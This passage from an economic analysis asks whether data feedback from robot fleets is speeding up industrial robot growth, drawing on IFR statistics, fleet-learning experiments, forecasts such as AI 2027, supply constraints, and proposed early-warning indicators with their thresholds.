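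A maker could avoid most of these problems by comparing software versions within its own fleet. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers retrain the software and test it against the frozen previous version, at the site where robots had failed and at other sites. If the maker also left some customers' robots on the old version for a few months, it could measure how much the new data had improved the robots in real work. To estimate *e*, it would have to check whether the customers who received the update first went on to order more robots. It would need to choose those customers at random, because eager customers might have bought more anyway. The IFR's surveys collect neither software versions nor repeat orders.

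### How much more data improves a robot

The best evidence on *b* comes from experiments with fleets that exist for training. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on two-armed robots learning five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. People first taught the robots with demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots learned only from their own successful attempts, and the training software gave extra weight to the parts of those attempts that resembled the moments before a failure.

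Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet meant more data. On the phone-packing task, the robots succeeded in 79.2% of trials before this stage. The rate rose to 86.7% after training on data from 16 robots and to 98.3% after training on data from 96. The researchers measured success on two robots that had supplied no training data, which shows that the improvement carried over to other machines of the same model.

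Even with this clean result, the value of *b* depends on how capability is defined. Six times as much data cut the failure rate from 13.3% to 1.7%, a factor of eight. If capability means the number of attempts per failure, *b* is about 1.2. If it means the success rate, which rose by only 13%, *b* is about 0.07. Either definition works in the model, as long as *e* uses the same one. Attempts per failure is probably closer to what a factory pays for, because someone has to deal with every failure. At 24 attempts an hour, the robots trained with the smaller fleet would need help about three times an hour, and those trained with the larger fleet about once every two and a half hours. The higher value of *b* is uncertain, though, because it depends on only two failures in 120 trials.

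More data did not always help. Training with eight robots left the success rate below its starting point on two of the five tasks. When the researchers trained with 16 robots but without the extra weight on relevant passages, the success rate for phone packing fell to 64.2%, so the training method mattered about as much as the size of the fleet. People also labelled every attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene afterwards, which few customers would do.

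The exponent probably also varies between tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the failure rate on three tasks fell as a power of the amount of data, but that the data needed rose steeply with the precision required. A flywheel that works for picking parcels could be much weaker for assembling electronics.

These results may not carry over to deployed robots. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws for robots mostly describe training before deployment, or extra computation during a single attempt. They do not directly describe a deployed robot that keeps learning from new experience, which the flywheel requires.

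Robots can also improve without fleet data. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person recordings of people. Each doubling of the hours lowered the models' prediction error by about the same amount, and lower error correlated with better performance on real robots. Sales from this kind of progress would belong in *g*₀, but they would look the same as sales from a flywheel in the IFR's counts.

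### How many of the five million robots return data?

The IFR does not record whether a robot sends data back to its developer, so the only evidence comes from the developers' own papers.

| Fleet | Robots | Data reported |
|---|---|---|
| Library robot (Grannen and colleagues) | 1 | 2,103 shelves in two weeks |
| Training fleet (*Learning from Fleet Experience*) | up to 96 | 9,834 attempts and 660 robot-hours in a one-day run |
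| Sereact's warehouse robots | not stated | over 500 million interactions |

The Sereact fleet is the only one of the three in commercial service. Amer, Bankovic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cortex 2.0* how this robotics company records camera images, forces and suction pressure while its robots handle goods for customers. They trained their model on 10 million interactions, 2% of the total, chosen to cover varied situations and failures. These interactions total more than 25,000 hours, or about nine seconds each.

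At nine seconds each, 500 million interactions are about 1.25 million hours of work. Around 70 robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, could have done that in three years, so a very large dataset can come from a fleet too small to show up in the IFR's totals. The 2% also suggests that a robot's thousandth similar pick adds little, so useful data may grow more slowly than the fleet, which would weaken the feedback.

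The Sereact results do not show how much the deployment data helped. The new model beat three publicly available ones on all four tasks, but it also used a different planning method, and each test had only 10 to 16 trials.

Amazon has also published evidence about robots close to commercial use. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) tested a learned method on workstations that resemble those of Amazon's Robin package-handling fleet. Over more than two million picks, the method failed 20% less often than one based on hand-written rules. This result measures performance, but it does not show how capability depends on the amount of data.

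Most of the 5.08 million industrial robots are poor sources of training data. A welding arm that repeats a stored program makes almost the same movement in every cycle, and many such arms have no camera. *Physical AI* notes that flywheels have worked best where a robot can easily detect success and so label its own experience. The library had a catalogue to check against, and the air pressure in a suction gripper shows whether it is holding a parcel, but the quality of a weld may be clear only after someone inspects it.

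The fleets in these papers probably amount to a few hundred robots, or less than 0.01% of the stock. Other companies surely collect data without publishing their numbers, but even 50,000 robots returning data would be only 1% of the stock.

With such a small share, a strong flywheel could run for years without being noticeable in the world total. If 1% of robots returned data and grew in number by 50% a year while the rest grew by 7%, the total stock would grow by 7.4% in the first year. After five years at those rates, total growth would be about 9%, which is how fast the stock grew in 2025 with no known contribution from fleet data.

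### Forecasts of much faster growth

Some forecasters expect robots to multiply far faster than any baseline. To double the stock of 5.08 million in one year, factories would have to install about 5.3 million robots, including some 221,000 to replace those retired in 2026 under the 12-year rule. That is nearly nine times the 603,000 they installed in 2025. In the minimal model, with *g*₀ at 3.5%, doubling every year would require *e* × *b* to be about 0.965.

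The fast-growth forecasts, however, do not rely on fleet data. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, superintelligent AI systems direct the construction of factories in special economic zones. By the end of 2028, these zones make a million new robots a month, about 20 times the 2025 rate of industrial robot installations. *AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and faster with it. One reference point for this estimate is that a car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year.

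The robot passage in *AI 2027* gives no starting stock, and its doubling time applies to the whole economy of the zones. It also doesn't specify what kinds of robots make up its million a month. If the count included small household machines, world production would already exceed that figure, at about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. *AI 2027* basically agrees with the account of an industrial explosion by Forethought, a research organisation.

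In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more detailed calculation. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also control robots. He then uses 2017 US data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots replaced all the workers, the economy could build its own workforce and reinvest most of its output. Binder finds that physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

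Binder describes robot production as rising from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. He starts near zero because he counts only robots that can work autonomously, so the five million robots in the IFR's count hardly affect his result. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would not change it much either.

Both forecasts depend on robots building more robots and factories, using skills supplied by AI. The data flywheel is a separate feedback loop in which robots gain skill from the fleet's experience. The slow growth of the robot stock in the IFR's statistics is weak evidence against either forecast, because today's robots do not meet the conditions in the forecasts. It does show that the rapid growth they describe has not begun among industrial robots.

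### Components, integration and demand

Sceptics can find their most useful numbers in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière's 2026 report for the research institute Epoch AI. They estimate that robot arm production has been doubling about every eight years, the same doubling time as the IFR's stock in 2025. To estimate how fast production could grow if demand surged, they look at cases such as American aircraft production in the Second World War. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times, which implies that production of arms and other established robot types could double every 10 to 16 months.

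At that pace, installations would take about two and a half to four years to reach 5.3 million a year. By then the stock would be well above five million, so doubling it in a year would require more than 5.3 million new robots.

| | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| IFR figures for 2025 | Industrial robots in use | 8 years |
| Denain and Rivière, recent trend | Yearly production of arms | about 8 years |
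| Denain and Rivière, after a demand shock | Yearly production of arms and other established types | 10 to 16 months |
| Binder, full automation | Physical output | about 1 year, or under 2 with construction lags |
| *AI 2027*, end of 2028 | Economy of the robot zones | about 1 year or less |

Precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy joint, are the robot components in tightest supply. The world makes about 17 million reducers of the three main types a year. If a six-axis arm needs one at each joint, 5.3 million arms would use about 32 million, nearly twice the world's annual output. Humanoid production would hit the limit sooner, at about 500,000 robots a year according to Denain and Rivière, because each humanoid needs several reducers of the scarcer types. But they consider a fourfold increase in reducer output by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and a 10- to 30-fold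 increase plausible if demand surged.

Building new factories adds a delay of six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If a surge began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. *AI 2027* has the world making 12 million robots a year two years earlier. Part of the difference is that Denain and Rivière assume ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, whereas *AI 2027* assumes superhuman ones.

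At the 2024 average price, 5.3 million arms would cost about $160 billion, and complete systems roughly three times as much. Engineers would also have to design and commission nearly nine times as many installations as in 2025. Robots that learn could reduce this work, because much of the cost of older robots came from programming every movement in advance. The other costs of a system would remain, and they may limit how much demand rises as robots become more capable. Binder answers that AI would eventually do the engineering too, and that slow adoption would only delay fast growth.

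Demand limited growth from 2021 to 2024, when installations stayed nearly flat. Suppliers could clearly have sold more robots in those years, since they sold 603,000 in 2025. Only a large rise in what robots can usefully do would lift this limit on growth. The number of humanoids is growing much faster, but Denain and Rivière consider its six-month doubling time anomalous because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

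The demand objection is the strongest against a flywheel today, because it concerns *e*, which none of the experiments measured. Shortages of components and factories would matter later, if *e* × *b* approached 1. They would then hold installations below the level the minimal model predicts, so the counts would understate how much more capable robots had become.

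## Which early signs would show that growth is speeding up?

The operational stock is the most quoted robot statistic, but it would be one of the last to show faster growth. If factories install 655,000 robots in 2026, as the IFR forecasts, the stock will grow by 8.5%. If installations instead jumped by 50% over 2025, to about 905,000, it would grow by 13.5%. The official stock grew by 16% in 2017, so even that jump in installations would leave its growth rate within the range of the past ten years.

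Publication adds a further delay. Suppose a surge begins in July 2027 and factories install 50% more robots from then on than the IFR's forecasts imply. Installations for the whole of 2027 would be only 25% higher, because the first half of the year was normal, and the stock would grow by 11.3%, close to its average since 2018. The IFR would publish that figure in September 2028, fourteen months after the surge began. It would publish data for the first full year of the surge in September 2029.

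### How a small segment hides in the total

Suppose factories installed 20,000 robots of a new kind in 2025 and that this number doubles every year, reaching 640,000 in 2030. That is slightly more than the 603,000 robots of all kinds that factories installed in 2025. Suppose also that all other installations grow by 4.5% a year, which is within the baseline. The last column shows how the stock would grow if installations of the new kind also grew by 4.5% a year.

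| Year | New kind installed | All installations | Growth in installations | Growth in the stock | Stock growth without the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40,000 | 649,000 | 7.7% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| 2027 | 80,000 | 717,000 | 10.4% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| 2028 | 160,000 | 825,000 | 15.2% | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| 2029 | 320,000 | 1,015,000 | 23.0% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 2030 | 640,000 | 1,367,000 | 34.6% | 13.3% | 5.0% |

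Until 2029 the stock grows by 8% to 10% a year, much as it did in 2025. Such steady growth would be unusual, because the 12-year rule will remove the many robots bought in 2017 from the stock in 2029, which should slow growth to about 5%. Comparing the stock with its projected path would reveal the new segment about two years earlier than comparing it with the previous year.

A separate count of the new kind of robot would reveal the doubling almost at once. But that count would be small, and small counts are erratic, as the service-robot survey shows, because one large order can double them.

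### The false alarm of 2021

Installations rose by 35% in 2021, according to figures the IFR published in autumn 2022. A forecaster who treated one year of growth above 30% as the start of a new trend would have announced one then, but installations barely changed until 2024. The IFR also overreacted, and its autumn 2022 forecast for 2025 was 14% too high.

The same rule would have given an alarm for 2011, when installations rose 38%, from about 121,000 to 166,000 in the IFR's complete world totals, and for 2017, when they rose about 32%. In the year after each of the three alarms, growth was between −4% and 6%. Each time, installations rose to a higher level and stayed near it for a while.

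Part of the 2021 jump was also a recovery. Installations were 25% above the previous record, set in 2018, so they had grown by an average of less than 8% a year since then. Measuring growth from the previous record rather than the previous year would have prevented the 2021 alarm, but not the 2017 one, because 2016 was also a record year.

A better rule could be based on how long growth has to last before it exceeds anything in the past. The next table uses the complete world totals since 2010, so it leaves out the one-year doubling of installations after the 2009 crisis.

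| Length of period | Highest average growth per year | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% | 2011 |
| 2 years | 25% | 2015–2017 |
| 3 years | 22% | 2014–2017 |
| 5 years | 20% | 2012–2017 |
| 6 years | 18% | 2012–2018 |

Growth would have to stay at 30% a year for two years, or at 20% for six, to stand out from this record. China's first wave of robot buying produced the long run of fast growth up to 2017, with no known contribution from fleet data.

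A standard statistical test gives similar answers. Between 2010 and 2025 installations grew by an average of 11% a year, and growth in single years typically differed from that average by about 13 percentage points (the standard deviation). If the years were independent, the average over *n* years would vary by 13 ÷ √*n* points. The number of years needed to tell two growth rates apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is then:

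years needed = (1.64 × 13 ÷ *d*)²

*d* is the gap between the two growth rates in log points, so 11% counts as 10.8 points, 20% as 18.2 and 30% as 26.2. Showing a speed-up from the 11% average would take about eight years of 20% growth or two years of 30% growth. With a 5% baseline, which is closer to the growth in installations since 2021, it would take three years at 20% or one year at 30%. The one-year rule failed in 2017 and 2021, so the longer waiting times are safer.

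The formula is only a guide because the years are not independent. A weak year has followed every jump, so a second strong year in a row would be better evidence of faster growth than the formula implies.

Installations could rise substantially while forecasters wait for evidence of faster growth. If installations grew by 30% a year from 2027, two years of data would be available in September 2029, when factories would already be installing about 1.4 million robots a year. If they grew by 20% a year, six years of data would be available in September 2033, when installations would be about 3.6 times the 2026 forecast.

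### Nordhaus's tests as a model

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether information technology was about to push American economic growth up without limit. For practical purposes, he defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year. He built a growth model in which information capital, such as computers and software, easily replaces labour, then derived the model's other predictions and compared each with American data.

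Six of his tests checked the model's predictions about production: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, an accelerating fall in the price of capital goods, more capital per unit of output, a rising share of information capital in all capital, and faster wage growth. The seventh tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. Five of the seven tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising as predicted, but at their current pace they were a century or more away from the level at which growth in his model takes off.

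Nordhaus considered faster productivity growth the model's central prediction but a weak test, because many other things can cause it. He gave more weight to capital's share of income, which is a more distinctive prediction of the model. He also valued tests that measurement errors hardly affect, such as a share of spending in current prices, which does not depend on how well statisticians adjust computer prices for quality.

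A data flywheel would ultimately increase robot installations, but so could a subsidy. Errors in coverage or employment data affect a comparison between two software versions in one maker's fleet much less than they affect any national total.

Nordhaus's extrapolation is also useful. Income from robots and their complete systems is roughly 0.09% of world output. If that income grew by 9% a year and the world economy by 3%, the share would reach 1% in about 43 years. If robot income grew by 5% a year instead, reaching 1% would take about 125 years.

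Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns this method into a regular monitor. It tracks 12 indicators, including three of the six in the published version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021), and new ones such as interest rates and electricity generation. The lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019 and uses the fitted model to simulate thousands of alternative histories, including normal fluctuations. If the latest one-year average is above 80% of the simulations, the lab counts it as mild evidence of a transformation, and if it is above 95%, as strong evidence.

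In July 2026, two of the 12 indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, about 2.4 of the 12 should be mild or strong by chance. Six were, but several of the indicators overlap. The lab also holds each trend flat after 2010, so an old trend counts as evidence merely by continuing. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuations of old trends.

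A test of whether robot growth is speeding up should compare new figures with a baseline that continues the past growth trend.

### Eight indicators and their present values

The earliest official figures come from China and Japan. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* (2026) belongs to a monthly series published about two weeks after each month ends. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) published its July to September statistics, *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), three weeks after the quarter ended.

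| Indicator | Source | Delay | Latest value | Reading that would count as a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installations against the IFR forecast | IFR | 9 months after the year ends | 603,000 in 2025, 5% above the forecast | Over 790,000 in 2026, or over 870,000 in 2029 |
| Installations outside China | IFR | 9 months | 249,000 in 2025, +1% | Over 360,000 in 2028 |
| Installations outside electronics and cars | IFR | 9 months or more | 287,000 in 2024, +2.5% | Over 15% a year for two years, across several industries |
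| Chinese output of industrial robots | National Bureau of Statistics of China | 2 weeks | +28% in the first half of 2026, +26% in October | Over 40% on average for six months |
| Orders for robots and components | JARA, company accounts | 3 to 6 weeks | Japanese robot orders +36%, shipments +5%, July–September 2026 | Orders and shipments both up over 30% for four quarters |
| Unit price against cumulative output | JARA (value ÷ units) | 3 weeks | Exported Japanese welding robots: ¥2.5 million each, +1.5% | Over 5% a year cheaper for the same type of robot |
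| Time to set up a new task | Makers and integrators | No regular publication | No published series | Fewer hours per task as a maker's fleet grows |
| Sales of data-returning robots against others | Makers | No regular publication | No published series | Twice the growth of other robots for three years, while those also grow |

The thresholds are judgements based on past values. The IFR's largest same-year forecast error was in 2021, when installations were 21% above its forecast. An error of the same size in 2026 would put installations at about 790,000. Only one of its six three-year forecasts was too low, by about 8%, and the 2029 threshold is based on that error. Outside China, installations grew by 13% a year from 2015 to 2018, and the same pace from 2025 would lead to 360,000 in 2028. Outside electronics and cars, growth has averaged about 7% a year since 2018, and the threshold is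 roughly double that.

None of the values available in November 2026 reaches its threshold, though Japanese orders come close.

With eight indicators, some false alarms are certain. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any year, independently of the others, there would be at least one in about a third of years and two or more in about 6%. But the indicators are not independent, because a boom raises several at once. Two alarms are therefore more convincing if they come from different kinds of evidence, such as Chinese output and set-up times.

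### China's monthly output

Chinese robot output grew 14.7% in December 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China, and 34.6% in August 2026, according to Global Times' *China's industrial output growth picks up in August* (2026). Growth was much steadier over longer periods. Output in the first half of 2026 was 537,689 robots, up 28.0%, the same rate as for the whole of 2025, so growth was fast but had not sped up through June. The bureau does not require companies to report for January, so each year's first figure covers January and February and arrives in March.

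Higher robot output in China does not necessarily mean more robots in Chinese factories. Customs data in *中国工业机器人贸易月度监测报告* (2026), from the Digital Economy Lab at Beijing's University of International Business and Economics, show that China's exports of industrial robots rose by 51.3% to $1.50 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, while imports rose by 11.1% to $1.25 billion. Installations outside China rose by only 1% that year, so either Chinese exports mostly replaced other countries' robots or the IFR missed many of them.

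In July 2026 the China Machinery Industry Federation reported that factories in 253 industry groups, more than half of the total, used Chinese-made robots. This number is a weak sign of acceleration, because a group is presumably included whether it uses ten robots or ten thousand.

American data give a clearer and earlier view than the world report of how widely growth is spread across industries. In June, The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026) gave preliminary figures by industry. Car factories installed 13,500 robots in 2025, 1% fewer than in 2024, while the food industry installed about 3,000, an increase of 30%. Outside the car industry, American installations rose by roughly 19%.

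### Orders and components

JARA's members received orders for 67,003 robots in July to September 2026, the ninth quarterly rise in a row, but shipped only 50,403. Orders come before shipments, so the gap could mean that installations will be much higher in 2027. It could also mean that suppliers cannot keep up. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc had a similar quarter in April to June. *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the company's orders rose by 37% to a record ¥281.9 billion, but that it raised its profit forecast for the year by only about 3%. The article cites higher costs and supply bottlenecks.

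JARA's totals also include machines that place components on circuit boards, which the IFR does not count as robots. Exports of these machines rose by 41.6% in value and accounted for more than 60% of the increase in the value of all shipments, but they made up only a tenth of the units shipped. Much of the record quarter's growth in value therefore came from machines that will never appear in the IFR's installation figures.

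Orders for parts could in principle give an even earlier warning. China's output of robot reducers rose 73.3% in January to April 2026, while its industrial robot output rose 25.7%, according to CGTN (2026). Sales at Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems, which makes precision reducers, rose 35.6% in July to September, according to finanzen.at's *Harmonic Drive Systems* (2026).

Demand for reducers does not show which robots are selling. According to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026), industrial, collaborative and humanoid robots all use harmonic reducers. Liao's *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (2026) links the growth of the gearbox business at Taiwan's Apex Dynamics to humanoids. A surge in reducer demand could therefore come from humanoids kept in laboratories.

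Orders for parts also swing more than sales of finished robots. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 robots a month and keeps enough gearboxes for two months of sales. If sales rise to 1,100, it needs gearboxes for 1,100 robots, plus enough for another 200 to restore its two-month reserve. Its order rises by 30% although sales rose by only 10%, then falls back the month after. A single strong quarter for component makers may mean only that robot makers expect growth.

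### Prices

Manufactured goods usually get cheaper as the industry gains experience. Economists describe this with an experience curve, in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Factories have bought roughly 7.8 million industrial robots so far. If prices fell by an assumed 20% per doubling, the 655,000 robots forecast for 2026 would lower them by about 2.6%. A fall of more than 5% a year, about twice that rate, could be an early sign that growth is speeding up.

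Price and quantity together are more informative than either alone, because cheaper production lowers prices and raises sales, while stronger demand raises both. The average value of a robot ordered from JARA's members rose by about 8% in the third quarter of 2026, while the number ordered rose by 36%, which suggests stronger demand. But some of the rise in average value comes from expensive circuit-board machines, and welding robots, a more uniform product, cost almost the same as a year earlier.

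A data flywheel should look more like stronger demand, because a robot that can do more is worth more to its buyer. If prices fall while sales rise, the cause is more likely to be large factories and tough competition, especially in China.

### Set-up time and repeat sales

The time needed to set up a robot for a new task is probably the most useful indicator that nobody publishes. The IFR says that easier programming and integration are reducing deployment costs, but gives no hours or prices. A maker or integrator could record the engineering hours spent between a robot's delivery and the point when it works unattended on a task new to its maker.

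Suppose a new task takes 200 hours when the maker has 1,000 robots in use, 150 hours at 2,000 and about 113 at 4,000. The hours fall by a quarter each time the fleet doubles. If they fell just as quickly at a maker whose fleet was not growing, better general AI models would be a more likely cause than fleet growth.

The table's threshold for data-returning robots also requires sales of other robots to grow, because customers who switch from one kind to the other don't add to the total.

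### Ordinary booms and data feedback

There were ordinary reasons for a robot boom in 2026. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reports that China's new five-year plan puts robotics at the centre of its industrial policy. American companies were bringing production home and could not find enough skilled workers. The IFR expects car makers' investments in South Korea to take effect in 2027 and 2028, so a rise there in those years would be unsurprising.

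In China, fixed-asset investment fell by 8.1% in the first ten months of 2026 while robot output kept growing, according to Global Times' *China’s economy generally stable in October, powered by innovation, industrial upgrading* (2026). Cheap credit or general optimism would usually raise investment of all kinds, so neither probably explains the growth in robot output. The strength was concentrated in particular industries. Profits in electronics doubled in the first nine months, helped by demand for AI computing, according to Global Times' *China's industrial profits rise 15.5% in first nine months of 2026* (2026). A government researcher quoted there also credits equipment upgrades and tax support for rising profits across industry.

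AI can increase robot sales without making any robot better. Data centres need chips and circuit boards, and the factories that make them buy robots. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) names AI-related investment as one source of demand for robots. A forecaster who saw AI spending and robot orders rise together could easily mistake this for self-reinforcing growth.

| What to look at | Subsidies, reshoring, cheap credit or AI spending | Data feedback |
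|---|---|---|
| Installations and component orders | Rise | Rise |
| Robots that return no data | Sell better too | Sell as before, or lose customers |
| Industries | Those with support or new factories | Those where a robot can detect its own mistakes |
| Robots already in use | Work as before | Fail less often after software updates |
| Makers | Most gain | Makers with the most data gain most |
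| When the support or spending ends | Sales fall | Growth slows but does not reverse |

The last row can take years to observe, and a subsidy may hide a fall for a while by bringing purchases forward. Suppose a company planned to buy 100 robots a year from 2026 to 2029, but a subsidy in 2027 and 2028 leads it to buy 150 in each of those years and none in 2029. Its purchases rise by 50% in 2027, but by only 22% a year over two years, which is below the 30% threshold based on the historical record. A one-year rule would count this as an acceleration, although the company buys as many robots over the four years as it had planned.

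Better performance from robots already in use is the sign that a boom in purchases is least likely to produce. A tax credit can persuade a factory to buy another robot, but it cannot make the factory's existing robots drop fewer parcels. Manufacturers already have failure data in their service records. If they published it by software version and fleet size, evidence of a feedback loop between fleet size and performance could appear within months, years before installation totals could confirm it.
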